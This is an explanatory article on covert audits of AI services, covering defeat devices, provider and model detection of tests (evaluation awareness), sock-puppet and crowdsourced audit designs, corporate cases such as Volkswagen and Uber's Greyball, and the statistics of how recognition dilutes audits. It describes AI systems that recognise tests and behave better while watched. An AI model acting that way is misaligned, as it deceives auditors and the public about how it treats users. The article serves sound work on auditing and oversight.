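# Disguising AI audits as ordinary use: sock puppets, realistic prompts, crowdsourcing and data donation

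## Why auditors disguise their queries, and the methods they use

In an outside audit of an AI service, people who do not work for the company that runs it (the provider) put questions to the service, record the answers and work out from them how it treats its users. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes the same procedure for search engines and similar systems, in which auditors query an algorithm repeatedly and infer its hidden workings from the results. The provider receives every question, and if it can tell which ones come from auditors, it can give auditors better answers than other users get. Some auditors therefore make their questions look like ordinary use, with methods that mostly come from social science and from research on online platforms.

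A hypothetical company runs a popular chatbot and earns commission from a lender. When members of the public ask what to do about credit card debt, the chatbot recommends a consolidation loan, and it mentions free debt counselling in only four answers out of ten. A consumer organisation tests the chatbot from accounts registered to its own office. The company recognises those accounts, and nine out of ten answers they receive mention free counselling. The organisation publishes a favourable report that quotes only genuine answers but is wrong about the advice the public gets.

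The organisation's questions were audit queries, prompts from someone who wants to learn how the service behaves and doesn't need the answer. A covert test, in which the auditor doesn't tell the provider that a test is happening or which accounts are taking part, might have caught the difference. Under disclosed access, the provider knows who the auditor is and often shares deeper information than the public can get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party checks on the leading AI developers, reserves the word "audit" for work with non-public information and considers tests of public products useful but insufficient. Its higher levels of assurance aim to rule out deception as well as honest error. The proposal also acknowledges that developers who grant access today have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. An auditor with access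 to logs and code can learn things that no outsider could, but someone still has to ask as a customer to find out what customers get without relying on the company's word.

### Defeat devices

A defeat device is a mechanism that detects a test and changes behaviour while the test lasts. The term comes from vehicle-emissions law and became famous in 2015 because of Volkswagen's diesel software. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the term to AI and requires three elements. The first is a discriminator, a property of the input that separates tests from ordinary use. The second is a concealed swap, in which the system behaves differently when that property is present and neither the system nor its operator has disclosed this. The third is a gap, meaning that the system scores better under test than in use by the test's own stated criterion.

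The definition refers only to inputs and outputs. Here π is the property, M is the system and φ is the stated criterion. The discriminator condition is that π is more or less common in tests than in use, P_test(π) ≠ P_use(π). The swap condition is that M answers differently when π is present than when it is absent, M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0). The gap condition is that the average score is higher under test than in use by at least some positive amount Δ, E_test[φ] − E_use[φ] ≥ Δ > 0. In the invented case, π is registration at the consumer organisation's office, φ is the share of answers that mention free counselling, and the gap is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

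A declared swap does not count as a defeat device. Ferrara's example is a safety filter that openly refuses a prompt because it resembles an attack. By the same rule, a company that announced a special version for accredited testers would not have a defeat device, however much that version differed from the public one. An operator may build a defeat device deliberately, or one may emerge from training without anyone planning it.

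Ferrara also excludes systems that merely do worse on unfamiliar input, on the ground that no property of the input switches their behaviour. This distinction can be hard to apply. Suppose the public makes more typing errors than auditors do, and the chatbot answers misspelt questions badly. Clean spelling then separates tests from ordinary use, nobody has declared it as a trigger, and the chatbot does better in tests. This formally meets all three conditions, although no part of the system serves to recognise tests. An auditor can remove the ambiguity by sending the same words from two accounts, only one of which the provider knows to be an evaluator's. If the accounts are otherwise alike, and the auditor repeats the question often enough to average out random variation, any remaining difference cannot come from the spelling.

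### Two detectors

The two-account comparison misses some cases, because either the provider's systems or the model itself can detect a test.

The provider holds information about the user and their connection as well as the conversation itself. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) says the company collects the names, contact details, dates of birth, payment information, transaction history, prompts and uploaded files of people who use services such as its chatbot, ChatGPT. It also collects the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the device and browser, the time zone, and the date and time of each request. According to the policy, the company also monitors content to prevent fraud and misuse. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, may ask consumer users to confirm their age or identity, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026).

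Companies keep such records for billing, security and product development, but could also use them to identify an auditor. The records also permit linkage, the inference that several accounts or queries come from the same operator. For example, a company could link forty accounts that share a payment card, or forty that all begin to ask about debt within the same hour. Ordinary screening can already get in researchers' way. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) reports that early runs of its automated accounts encountered bans and failed IP-address checks.

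The language model that writes the answer has less information. It receives the text of the conversation, any hidden instructions from the provider, and, in some products, notes from earlier conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that ChatGPT updates its stored memories when something in a chat looks useful for later ones. Payment details and login times do not ordinarily reach the model, though a provider could pass them along. But the model can notice signs of a test in the writing, such as a multiple-choice layout, a tidy hypothetical, or a hint that someone is monitoring. A model's ability to tell that a conversation is a test is usually called evaluation awareness.

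Some of the triggers Ferrara lists are in metadata outside the message's content, such as the address to which software sends its request. Others are in the text, including prompt patterns, cues about who is speaking and signs of oversight. A distribution fingerprint appears only across a set of queries, when the set as a whole differs from typical use even though no single query matches a known pattern. The provider is well placed to find such a fingerprint because it holds all of the auditor's queries and everyone else's.

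The provider's systems can also read the conversation, so wording that reveals a test to the model can reveal it to the provider too. The provider also records much that the model never sees. An auditor who disguises only the wording, or only these other records, can still be detected. If the model recognises the debt question as a test from its phrasing, it gives both accounts in the comparison the good answer, and the difference between them disappears. If the auditor copies a real customer's question word for word but sends it from the office account, the provider can identify the test from the account alone. Detectability is how well a provider can separate audit queries from ordinary ones given everything it can observe. It is a matter of degree, since any detector misses some tests and wrongly flags some customers.

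How auditors access the service also matters, because software usually queries a model through an API (a programming interface), while the public mostly uses a website or app. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) compares manual tests of the real chatbot with automated tests of a copy. Automation is faster, probably cheaper and allows many more prompts, but the copy may not behave like the original. The framework's minimum safeguard is a small manual audit to check that the two agree. API tests are also harder to disguise, because the provider can easily tell API traffic from app traffic.

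### From paired testing to algorithm audits

Landlords and employers rarely discriminate in front of an inspector, a problem social scientists had to solve decades before chatbots existed. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the audit study to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who developed it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Its core method is paired testing, in which two applicants who match in every relevant way except one trait, such as race, approach the same landlord or employer, and the researcher compares how they are treated.

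In a correspondence test, the researcher sends employers equivalent résumés that differ in a cue such as the first name (Emily or Lakisha). Other studies hire testers who apply for a job, ask for a mortgage or try to buy a car in person. This lets researchers study face-to-face treatment, which they can't do with letters, but two people always differ in more than one way, and testers who expect discrimination may unintentionally provoke it. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) stresses that many of these studies grew out of social justice work in which researchers collaborated with the communities concerned. All of these studies depend on the landlord or employer not knowing about the test.

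Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to internet platforms. They expected organised corporate opposition, because an audit of a search engine is about one company, while a housing study estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually. Disguise is also harder on a platform, which receives all the tests, keeps the records and can compare them. A landlord in the 1970s met a couple of testers among many callers and had little chance of noticing a pattern.

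Sandvig and colleagues set out five audit designs. In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm itself. They doubted that this would achieve much, because companies guard their code and a complicated system's behaviour depends as much on its data as on its instructions. Language models are even harder to audit this way because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. A noninvasive user audit asks users what they experienced or has them share their queries and results. This doesn't disturb the platform, but people misremember, and without random assignment the researcher can seldom say what caused a difference. In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated requests without trying to act like a user, perhaps faster than any person could.

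The remaining two designs come directly from paired testing. In a sock-puppet audit, computer programs pose as users, typically through false accounts. The researcher controls every trait and can test categories that real people may not want to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. The hope is that the platform cannot tell the puppets from its users. A crowdsourced audit is the same except that recruited people replace the programs. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising of the five designs, and imagined a version in which volunteers act as "secret shoppers".

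Later lists keep most of this scheme. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), written for British regulators, lists six methods because it separates API audits from scraping. It warns that a sock puppet is at best a proxy for a real user. In its version of the crowdsourced audit, people record what a platform shows them during their own use, for instance with a browser extension. Because these people ask questions for their own reasons, detecting this kind of audit is different from detecting one that uses assigned prompts, which are audit queries even when real customers type them.

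### Five methods for chatbots and other AI services

Code audits and plain scraping involve no disguise. Five other methods do, or make disguise unnecessary, and auditors can combine several of them.

A synthetic persona is the invented person a sock puppet pretends to be, with an age, location, interests and writing style. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a language model plays each persona. The model's instructions specify the persona's gender, age, race, education, US city and group in Pew's Political Typology, which sorts Americans into nine groups by political outlook.

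A new account doesn't look like a regular customer's, so an auditor may first give it a history of past conversations, stored memories and settings. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), which studies what chatbots do with the data of users who have died, gave accounts on ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika a false name, age, country, hobbies and a mock credit card number. The researchers waited a day before asking their audit questions. They wanted to imitate long-term use and the memories it leaves, though one day of invented facts provides much less history than months of real conversation.

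Prompt matching means choosing or writing audit prompts so that their distribution resembles that of real users' prompts. This makes it harder to identify an audit from patterns across its prompts. One polished question about debt may pass as natural, but five hundred of similar length with no typing errors probably will not. Matching changes only the text of the prompts, so it does not disguise the account that sends them.

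In a crowdsourced audit of a chatbot, recruited users send assigned prompts from their own accounts, so the payment record, device and history are genuine. The audit is most likely to be detected through its prompts, particularly if many accounts send the same one in the same week.

In data donation, real users give researchers a copy of conversations they had for their own purposes, so researchers need no audit queries. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used that right to gather ChatGPT histories, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) extended the approach to Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The provider learns only that a user has asked for a copy, after the conversations are over. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 1,633,986 access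 requests from users worldwide in 2024, or roughly 4,500 a day, so a single request reveals little. However, researchers cannot choose the questions, so if no donor asked about debt, the histories contain nothing about it.

| Method | Who writes the prompt | Whose account sends it | What the provider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic persona | The auditor, or a language model playing the persona | The auditor's | Sign-up, payment, network, device and timing; links between accounts; the text |
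| Realistic account history | The auditor or a language model | The auditor's, after a build-up period | All of the above, plus the build-up itself |
| Prompt matching | The auditor, who imitates or reuses real users' prompts | The auditor's, unless recruited users send the prompts | The usual account records; text closer to ordinary use |
| Crowdsourced audit | The auditor | A recruited user's own | A genuine account; similar prompts across many accounts |
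| Data donation | The user, for the user's own purposes | The user's own | An ordinary conversation, and later a request for a copy of the data |

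## Companies that recognised inspectors or fake accounts

Carmakers and a ride-hailing firm have done much the same thing as the fictional company that gave auditors better debt advice, and their methods are documented in detail. There is less to report about AI companies. Anthropic has described how it finds large networks of fake accounts and how it passes some requests to a weaker model. None of these cases shows an AI provider cheating an auditor.

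A company that recognises a test while it is running can change the result. If it identifies the tester's account only afterwards, it can't alter what the tester saw, but it can dispute the findings or prepare for the next test.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators test a new car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The car follows a fixed speed profile meant to imitate an ordinary trip. The American city profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers about 11 miles. Regulators publish these profiles so that any laboratory can repeat the test, and manufacturers therefore know exactly how a car under test will move.

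*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains how Volkswagen exploited this. The researchers collected copies of the engine software from the company's repair portal and from car enthusiasts who trade such files, and reconstructed the steps the engine computer used to decide whether a test was under way.

When the engine started, the computer checked that the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures and the air pressure were within set limits. Ordinary starts met these limits easily. The engine then ran in a clean mode while the computer checked for anything that would rule out a test. From 2007 the most elaborate check compared distance with time. For each test profile k, the software stored a lower curve L_k and an upper curve U_k. If t is the time since the car first passed a certain speed and d is the distance driven, the trip still fitted profile k as long as

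L_k(t) ≤ d ≤ U_k(t).

If a trip left this band even once, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out every profile, the engine switched to a dirtier mode. The software checked five profiles in 2007, seven in 2009 and ten in a later version. Some of the later bands were loose. Ten official test cycles fitted within one of them, so many real trips must have too. For the loose bands, Volkswagen added a check on whether the steering wheel had been turned, which is seldom necessary during a dynamometer test. The researchers found this check in software dated December 2014, when California's air regulator was already investigating the company's cars.

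In the dirtier mode, the engine could feed less exhaust gas back into its intake, which produces less soot but more nitrogen oxides. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Contag and colleagues cite a commercial motive from the New York attorney general's complaint: the soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, but the rules required 120,000.

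Volkswagen needed a detection rate (the share of tests the detector recognised) close to 100%, because the car could fail any test that the detector classified as an ordinary trip. It could tolerate a high false-positive rate (the share of ordinary trips classified as tests), because those errors only made the car run clean for longer than Volkswagen wanted.

Cruder devices have worked on the same principle. In the early 1990s, General Motors' Cadillacs ran a dirtier fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, since official tests took place with it off. The company paid an $11 million fine. In the Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found a timer that cut back the cleaning of the nitrogen oxide trap 1,600 seconds after the engine started, regardless of how the car was driven. A standard test lasts about that long. Fiat Chrysler had denied using any mechanism that detects tests, and had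 not acknowledged this one when the study came out.

A dishonest AI provider could also evade an audit without identifying the auditors. It could treat every new account as a possible test and start recommending the lender's loan only after some weeks of ordinary use. A consumer organisation that opened fresh accounts would then get good advice on all of them. This is one reason some auditors build up an account's history before they ask their questions.

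Measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's defeat device, which laboratory tests could not reveal because the cars ran clean in the laboratory. The EPA accused the company in September 2015 and announced a week later that it would start screening cars for defeat devices. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The software study came after the exposure and found the device in 406 of the 924 software versions that the researchers could analyse. At least one test profile was active in 333 of those 406.

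Measuring a car's emissions on the road resembles asking the debt question as a customer would. The software study is harder to imitate. UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* (2017) reports that the team found its evidence in files anyone could obtain, but a chatbot's monitoring systems run on the provider's servers, and customers never have a copy.

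### Uber's Greyball

Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without a permit in December 2014, and city inspectors posed as riders to build a case against it. Uber had already identified some of them with a tool called Greyball, which the New York Times revealed in *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (2017). Employees weighed about a dozen signs that a user might be an official, including where they opened the app and their payment card, phone and social media profiles. Uber showed the users it tagged a false version of the app, with nonexistent cars or no cars. If a driver picked up a tagged user by mistake, Uber sometimes phoned the driver with instructions to end the ride.

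The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber tagged 17 accounts in the city and refused 29 ride requests between 5 and 19 December 2014. One inspector booked four rides outside a concert hall within half an hour, and the driver cancelled every time. The bureau traced 16 of the tagged accounts to government officials, which suggests that Uber seldom tagged the wrong person in Portland. The detection rate is unknown, because nobody has counted the inspectors whom Uber missed. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber could also use the tool to ignore or cancel requests from places near enforcement agencies, which would have affected anyone who happened to be there.

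The inspectors knew in 2014 that Uber was evading them, according to Willamette Week (2017), but the mechanism remained secret until March 2017, when four current and former employees talked to The New York Times and gave it documents. Uber then admitted the Portland tagging in a letter to the city. The inspectors had noticed the evasion because four cancelled rides in a row are conspicuous, whereas a chatbot that gave inspectors unusually good advice would not arouse the same suspicion.

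Uber said the programme refused rides to people who broke its terms of service, such as attackers, competitors and opponents who colluded with officials in secret stings. Employees told The New York Times that it grew partly out of measures to protect drivers, whom taxi workers had attacked in several countries. A system that tags dangerous users can also tag inspectors. AI providers also screen accounts for fraud and abuse, so this screening is not evidence that a provider treats auditors differently.

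Portland's officials also looked for evasion by Uber and its competitor Lyft after April 2015, when Uber received a permit and removed the tags. In the city, inspectors had ordered rides through the app, so a company that recognised them could have sent its best drivers. At the airport, they had walked up to waiting cars, so the company could not choose which drivers they met. If the companies had been selecting drivers for inspectors, the drivers ordered by app should have done better. The bureau had carried out more than 3,500 inspections, including some of taxis, and found no marked difference between the two settings in how drivers failed, or in their ages or length of service.

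Neither this comparison nor the two-account comparison for chatbots depends on knowing how a company might spot an inspector. But Portland's version has weaknesses. Airport drivers may differ from other drivers for reasons unrelated to inspections, and a company might evade inspectors in a way that doesn't affect which driver arrives. The bureau conceded that finding no evidence of such a tool did not prove that none was in use.

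The bureau also sent a survey to sixty other agencies. Seventeen replied. Seven had suspected evasion by software, and four said they had evidence of it, though one agency's evidence was only an impression that drivers took twice as long to reach undercover inspectors. Agencies with suspicions may have been more likely to reply, so these numbers are not a reliable measure of how common the practice was.

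### Meta's advertising library

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, improved its inspection results without identifying any inspectors. Since 2018 it has run the Ad Library, a public database of its adverts that anyone can search by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators, upset by the many scam adverts, were using the library to judge how well Meta dealt with them. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which would cost it revenue.

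Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), first published on 31 December 2025, describes internal documents about Meta's response to pressure over fraudulent adverts in Japan. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of Meta's Ad Library most often searched for to find such adverts. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted adverts that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. They wrote that they wanted to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, their searches found fewer than 100 such adverts in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said fraudulent adverts were decreasing, and Japan did not impose advertiser verification rules.

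Meta then extended the method to other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Staff compiled keyword lists for each country to imitate searches regulators might make. They also set the library to show only active adverts by default, which hid those Meta had already blocked, and to recheck the adverts that each new search found.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said there was nothing misleading about removing scam adverts, and that fewer of them in the library meant fewer on the platform. The deleted adverts did stop running, which was better for people who would have seen them. But the library stops being a fair sample when staff choose what to delete by guessing what regulators will search for. Suppose a country has 10,000 scam adverts and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 reduces scam adverts by 5%, but the regulators see a fall of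 100%. The real totals were far larger. Meta estimated in a December 2024 document that its users worldwide saw 15 billion high-risk scam adverts a day, according to the Reuters articles that the Pulitzer Prizes reprint as *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

Comparing two accounts would not have exposed this, because anyone who searched for a listed keyword got the same cleaned results, whether they were a regulator or an ordinary user. An AI provider could do the equivalent by improving its answers to questions it expects auditors to ask, particularly if earlier audits published their questions. Disguising the account doesn't help against that, so the auditor needs questions the provider has not predicted.

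One of the Reuters reporters, Jeff Horwitz, also tested Meta himself. In November 2025 he placed adverts that asked viewers whether they wanted a return of 10% a week. He used his own name and bought the adverts through agencies, some of which Meta listed as trusted partners. They ran for a week and appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people. When he had tried earlier without such an agency, Meta's systems quickly shut down the adverts they flagged, whereas adverts from the privileged agency accounts were supposed to get a human review first. His results depended heavily on which account he used, and there was no sign in either case that Meta had recognised him as a journalist. An AI auditor who gets different answers from two accounts should check for ordinary commercial differences between them before suspecting a defeat device.

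Only Volkswagen's deception was discovered through measurement. The public learned how Greyball worked from employees, and about Meta's searches from internal documents. If an AI provider were adjusting its answers for auditors, the public might well learn of it the same way, years later or not at all. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that no provider has done this.

### A tester's account reconstructed from logs

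On 16 November 2023 Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media in the United States, published screenshots from the social network X showing adverts for Apple, IBM and other large companies next to posts praising Hitler. Several advertisers left. X sued Media Matters on 20 November, and its complaint described in detail how the Media Matters tester had used the site.

According to X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2023), Media Matters used an account more than thirty days old, which avoided a filter on adverts shown to new users. The account followed 30 others, all of which belonged to large advertisers or posted extreme content, while a typical active user follows 219. The tester scrolled and refreshed so often that the account received 13 to 15 times as many adverts per hour as an ordinary user's. X also claimed that no other user had seen the IBM, Comcast or Oracle adverts beside the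 same posts, and that the published pairings made up about one in 110 million of the adverts and posts shown that day.

These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, not a court's findings. Brewer (2026), in *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, reported that in April a judge ended a long fight over documents by ordering Media Matters to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process. The complaint still shows how much a platform can reconstruct once it knows what to look for. The screenshots would have helped, since each showed an advert next to a particular post, and X could check its records for the accounts that had received both. Setting the account to private hid whom it followed from other users, but not from X.

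Nothing in the complaint suggests that X recognised the tester at the time or changed what the account received. X's systems delivered the embarrassing adverts. Techdirt's *Media Matters’ Very Strong Response To Elon Musk’s Very Dumb Lawsuit*, a commentary hostile to X, argues that the complaint thereby admits that the screenshots were genuine. The dispute is over how typical they were. X objects that the tester produced the result by behaving as few users do, an objection that would apply to any artificial account, however well disguised. X said Media Matters should have followed real users and recorded what they saw.

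That criticism is fair if the claim is about what users usually see, but much weaker if the claim is only that X's safeguards can fail. Similarly, asking a chatbot forty questions that press for bad debt advice may show that it can give such advice, but not how often customers receive it. If the auditor publishes the exact prompts and answers, the provider can probably find the accounts in its logs and examine everything else they did.

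X's thirty-day filter treated new accounts differently from established ones, apparently to protect its advertisers. A tester with a new account would have seen cleaner pages than most users did and might have reported that X had no problem, even though nobody at X was trying to mislead testers.

### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

The fullest public description of how an AI provider finds hidden operators concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but a competitor can also do it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over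 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Some of the signals that Anthropic names come from outside the conversation, such as network addresses, details attached to each request, shared payment methods, and accounts whose activity rose and fell together. Anthropic says that such details led it to particular researchers in DeepSeek's case. Other signals were in the prompts, which were repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills, such as coding. In Anthropic's example, a single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts form a recognisable pattern.

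Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So at least one provider can recognise a coordinated operation early enough to change the answers the operation receives. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't say whether it recognised the other two campaigns during the copying or afterwards, or how many exchanges had taken place when it first noticed any of the three.

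An audit is usually much smaller than the copying campaigns, whose 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A consumer organisation with forty accounts that each asked 25 questions would send 1,000 prompts, compared with about 16 million exchanges in the campaigns. Detectors that depend on enormous volume would probably miss it. But providers can also link accounts by details that don't depend on volume, such as a shared payment card, and Anthropic's evidence shows that they can do so in a large investigation. It is unknown whether they routinely do so for a few dozen accounts.

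Audits and copying campaigns can also use similar prompts. Both may include many versions of one question. Some of the traffic that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek consisted of prompts on politically sensitive subjects or requests for Claude to grade answers against set criteria, and researchers who study political bias or compare models might send the same kinds of prompts. A detector built to catch copying could therefore also flag an audit.

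The announcement does not give enough information to calculate a detection rate, because the 24,000 accounts include only those Anthropic found. It also gives no false-positive rate, so readers cannot tell how many legitimate customers the same methods flagged. Anthropic also used the findings politically, to argue for export controls on advanced chips. That is no reason to dismiss the accusation, but all the evidence for it comes from Anthropic.

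Some of Anthropic's countermeasures could affect auditors. It tightened checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because fraudulent customers had often used them to gain access. University researchers may well apply through the same programmes. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud companies, so an auditor who tests several services from the same set-up might become recognisable to all of them after one has flagged it. However, Anthropic describes this sharing only in connection with copying.

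### Requests that a weaker model answers

In the February announcement, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful for illicit distillation without degrading the service for legitimate customers. It did not say it was already using them. Such safeguards make the quality of an answer depend on how the provider classifies the user, so a researcher it misclassifies gets a degraded answer.

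The question became practical when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation would go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, called the settings "deliberately more conservative" and acknowledged that some legitimate scientific or security work could also go to the weaker model. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* adds that requests about building cutting-edge AI are rerouted too, and that users see a message when the weaker model is responding.

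Two days after the launch, WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic had also been using hidden guardrails to alter Fable 5's answers to suspected distillation requests without notifying users. Researchers objected that secretly degrading answers could distort evaluations of the model. Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly route such requests to Opus 4.8 from then on.

The visible version is a declared swap, so it falls outside Ferrara's definition of a defeat device. The hidden version is closer to one because it changed the answers to requests with a certain property without the user's knowledge. Whether it meets the third condition, that the system scores better under test than in use, depends on what the auditor measures. If an audit of debt advice looked like distillation, the auditor would get worse answers than the public, and the service would score too low. If the audit tested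 whether the model could help with something dangerous, worse answers would make the model look safer than it was. There is no evidence that Anthropic aimed the guardrail at auditors.

Anthropic says on a help page that automated classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, that the switch to another model is meant to be visible, and that it is working to reduce false positives. An auditor who keeps the notices of these switches can at least separate out the weaker model's answers, but software that saves only the text of each answer could mix the two models' answers without anyone noticing.

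WinBuzzer points out that making a safeguard visible has drawbacks for the provider, since attackers can probe it more easily and false positives may rise while the classifiers improve. A company can therefore have a sound security reason for hiding how it classifies its users. Uber also gave security as a reason for Greyball, and an outsider who sees only the answers has little evidence for telling a hidden safeguard from a hidden response to auditors.

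## How much recognition distorts an audit

An AI provider's detection rate, t, is the share of audit queries it flags as audits, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of ordinary queries it flags. These rates determine how far an audit's results can differ from what the public gets, and how many more queries the auditor needs.

### The distance between audit queries and ordinary ones

Suppose a provider sorts questions about debt into three kinds:

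| Kind of question | Share of ordinary queries | Share of audit queries |
|---|---|---|
| Contains typing errors | 50% | 20% |
| Short and clean | 40% | 30% |
| Long and polished | 10% | 50% |

The total variation distance between the two columns, V, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their rows, so V = ½(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.4. It is also the largest possible gap between the columns' totals over any set of rows. The long, polished questions alone give this maximum, 50% − 10% = 40 points. Adding the short, clean ones reduces the gap to 80% − 50% = 30 points.

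A detector makes the same kind of choice, since it flags some queries and lets the rest pass. For any detector, therefore,

t − f ≤ V.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the same limit in terms of errors. If half of all queries came from auditors, even the best detector would misclassify (1 − V)/2 of all queries, or 30% in the example. If V were zero, a provider could flag 80% of audit queries only by also flagging 80% of ordinary ones.

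Researchers often report a detector's AUC instead. This is the chance that the detector ranks a random audit query as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the best possible AUC is about 0.74.

V must be calculated from everything the provider observes. Extra information never lowers V, because the provider can ignore whatever doesn't help. An auditor who compares only the wording of audit prompts and real ones therefore gets a lower bound on V. V is 1 for queries sent from the consumer organisation's office account, however natural their wording.

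### What a partly recognised audit measures

Suppose the chatbot mentions free debt counselling to 55% of homeowners who ask about debt but only 45% of renters. An auditor sends the same question from homeowner and renter personas. If the provider flags a share t of the renter personas and treats them like homeowners, the chatbot mentions counselling to a share 0.55t + 0.45(1 − t) of all renter personas. The audit then measures a gap of (1 − t)d, where d is the true gap of 10 percentage points.

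A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. When both rates are near 50%, the number of queries needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / gap².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of finding a gap that exists. A 10-point gap needs about 392 queries per group. Recognition shrinks the gap to (1 − t) times its size, and because the formula divides by the square of the gap, the required number of queries is multiplied by 1/(1 − t)².

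| Share of audit queries flagged, t | Gap the audit measures | Queries needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 392 |
| 0.2 | 8 points | 613 |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 1,570 |
| 0.8 | 2 points | 9,800 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 points | 157,000 |

If the provider flagged 80% of the queries without the auditor knowing, an audit planned for 392 queries per group would have only about a 9% chance of a statistically significant result. With 9,800 queries per group, the auditor would probably find that renters get worse advice, but would estimate the gap at about 2 points instead of 10. Dividing the estimate by 1 − t would correct it, but outsiders generally don't know t.

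In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of dilution in a related problem, detecting whether a company that sells access to an openly available model is secretly answering with a cheaper one. They simulated providers that used the substitute for anything from none to all of the queries. For each of 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, they scored one answer from the service and 100 from a genuine copy of the model, then recorded where the service's answer ranked. If the service uses the genuine model, these ranks should spread evenly.

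Averaged over all rates of substitution, the test detected a heavily compressed version of Meta's Llama model 64% of the time and a similarly compressed version of Google's Gemma 39% of the time. When the substitute had hidden instructions to ignore its safeguards, the test detected it 86% to 90% of the time. It detected a more mildly compressed Gemma only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. A large change in behaviour can be detected even when the substitute answers only a small share of queries, but a subtle change becomes hard to detect once the original model answers even a few of them.

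Recognition does much less damage to an audit of whether something happens at all than to an audit of how often it happens, because one answer can be enough to prove misconduct. Suppose that every unrecognised query gets an answer with an undisclosed advert for the lender. The auditor then needs only one unrecognised query, and ln(20)/(1 − t) queries give a 95% chance of sending at least one, by a formula that Srivastava uses for rare faults. That is 15 queries if the provider recognises 80% of them (t = 0.8), and about 3,000 if it recognises 999 in every 1,000.

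### Linked queries

A detector that is almost useless on one query can become accurate once the provider links many queries to the same operator. Suppose the detector gives each query a suspicion score, and audit queries score slightly higher on average. Adding up m scores multiplies the average difference by m but the random spread only by √m, so the two kinds of traffic become easier to separate. If the scores are independent and follow normal distributions with equal variance,

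AUC over m queries = Φ(√m × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one query)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An AUC of 0.55 for one query becomes 0.65 over 10 linked queries, 0.74 over 25 and 0.90 over 100. If the provider accepts a false-positive rate of 20%, its detection rate rises from 25% for a single query to about 83% for 100 linked ones.

The last section imagined a consumer organisation with forty accounts that each ask 25 questions. If the provider can't connect the accounts, it can judge each one with an AUC of 0.74. One shared payment card could let it link all forty and combine their 1,000 queries, which would raise the AUC above 0.999. A single conversation can also reveal much more than this example assumes. Ferrara cites an AUC of 0.83 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at recognising test conversations.

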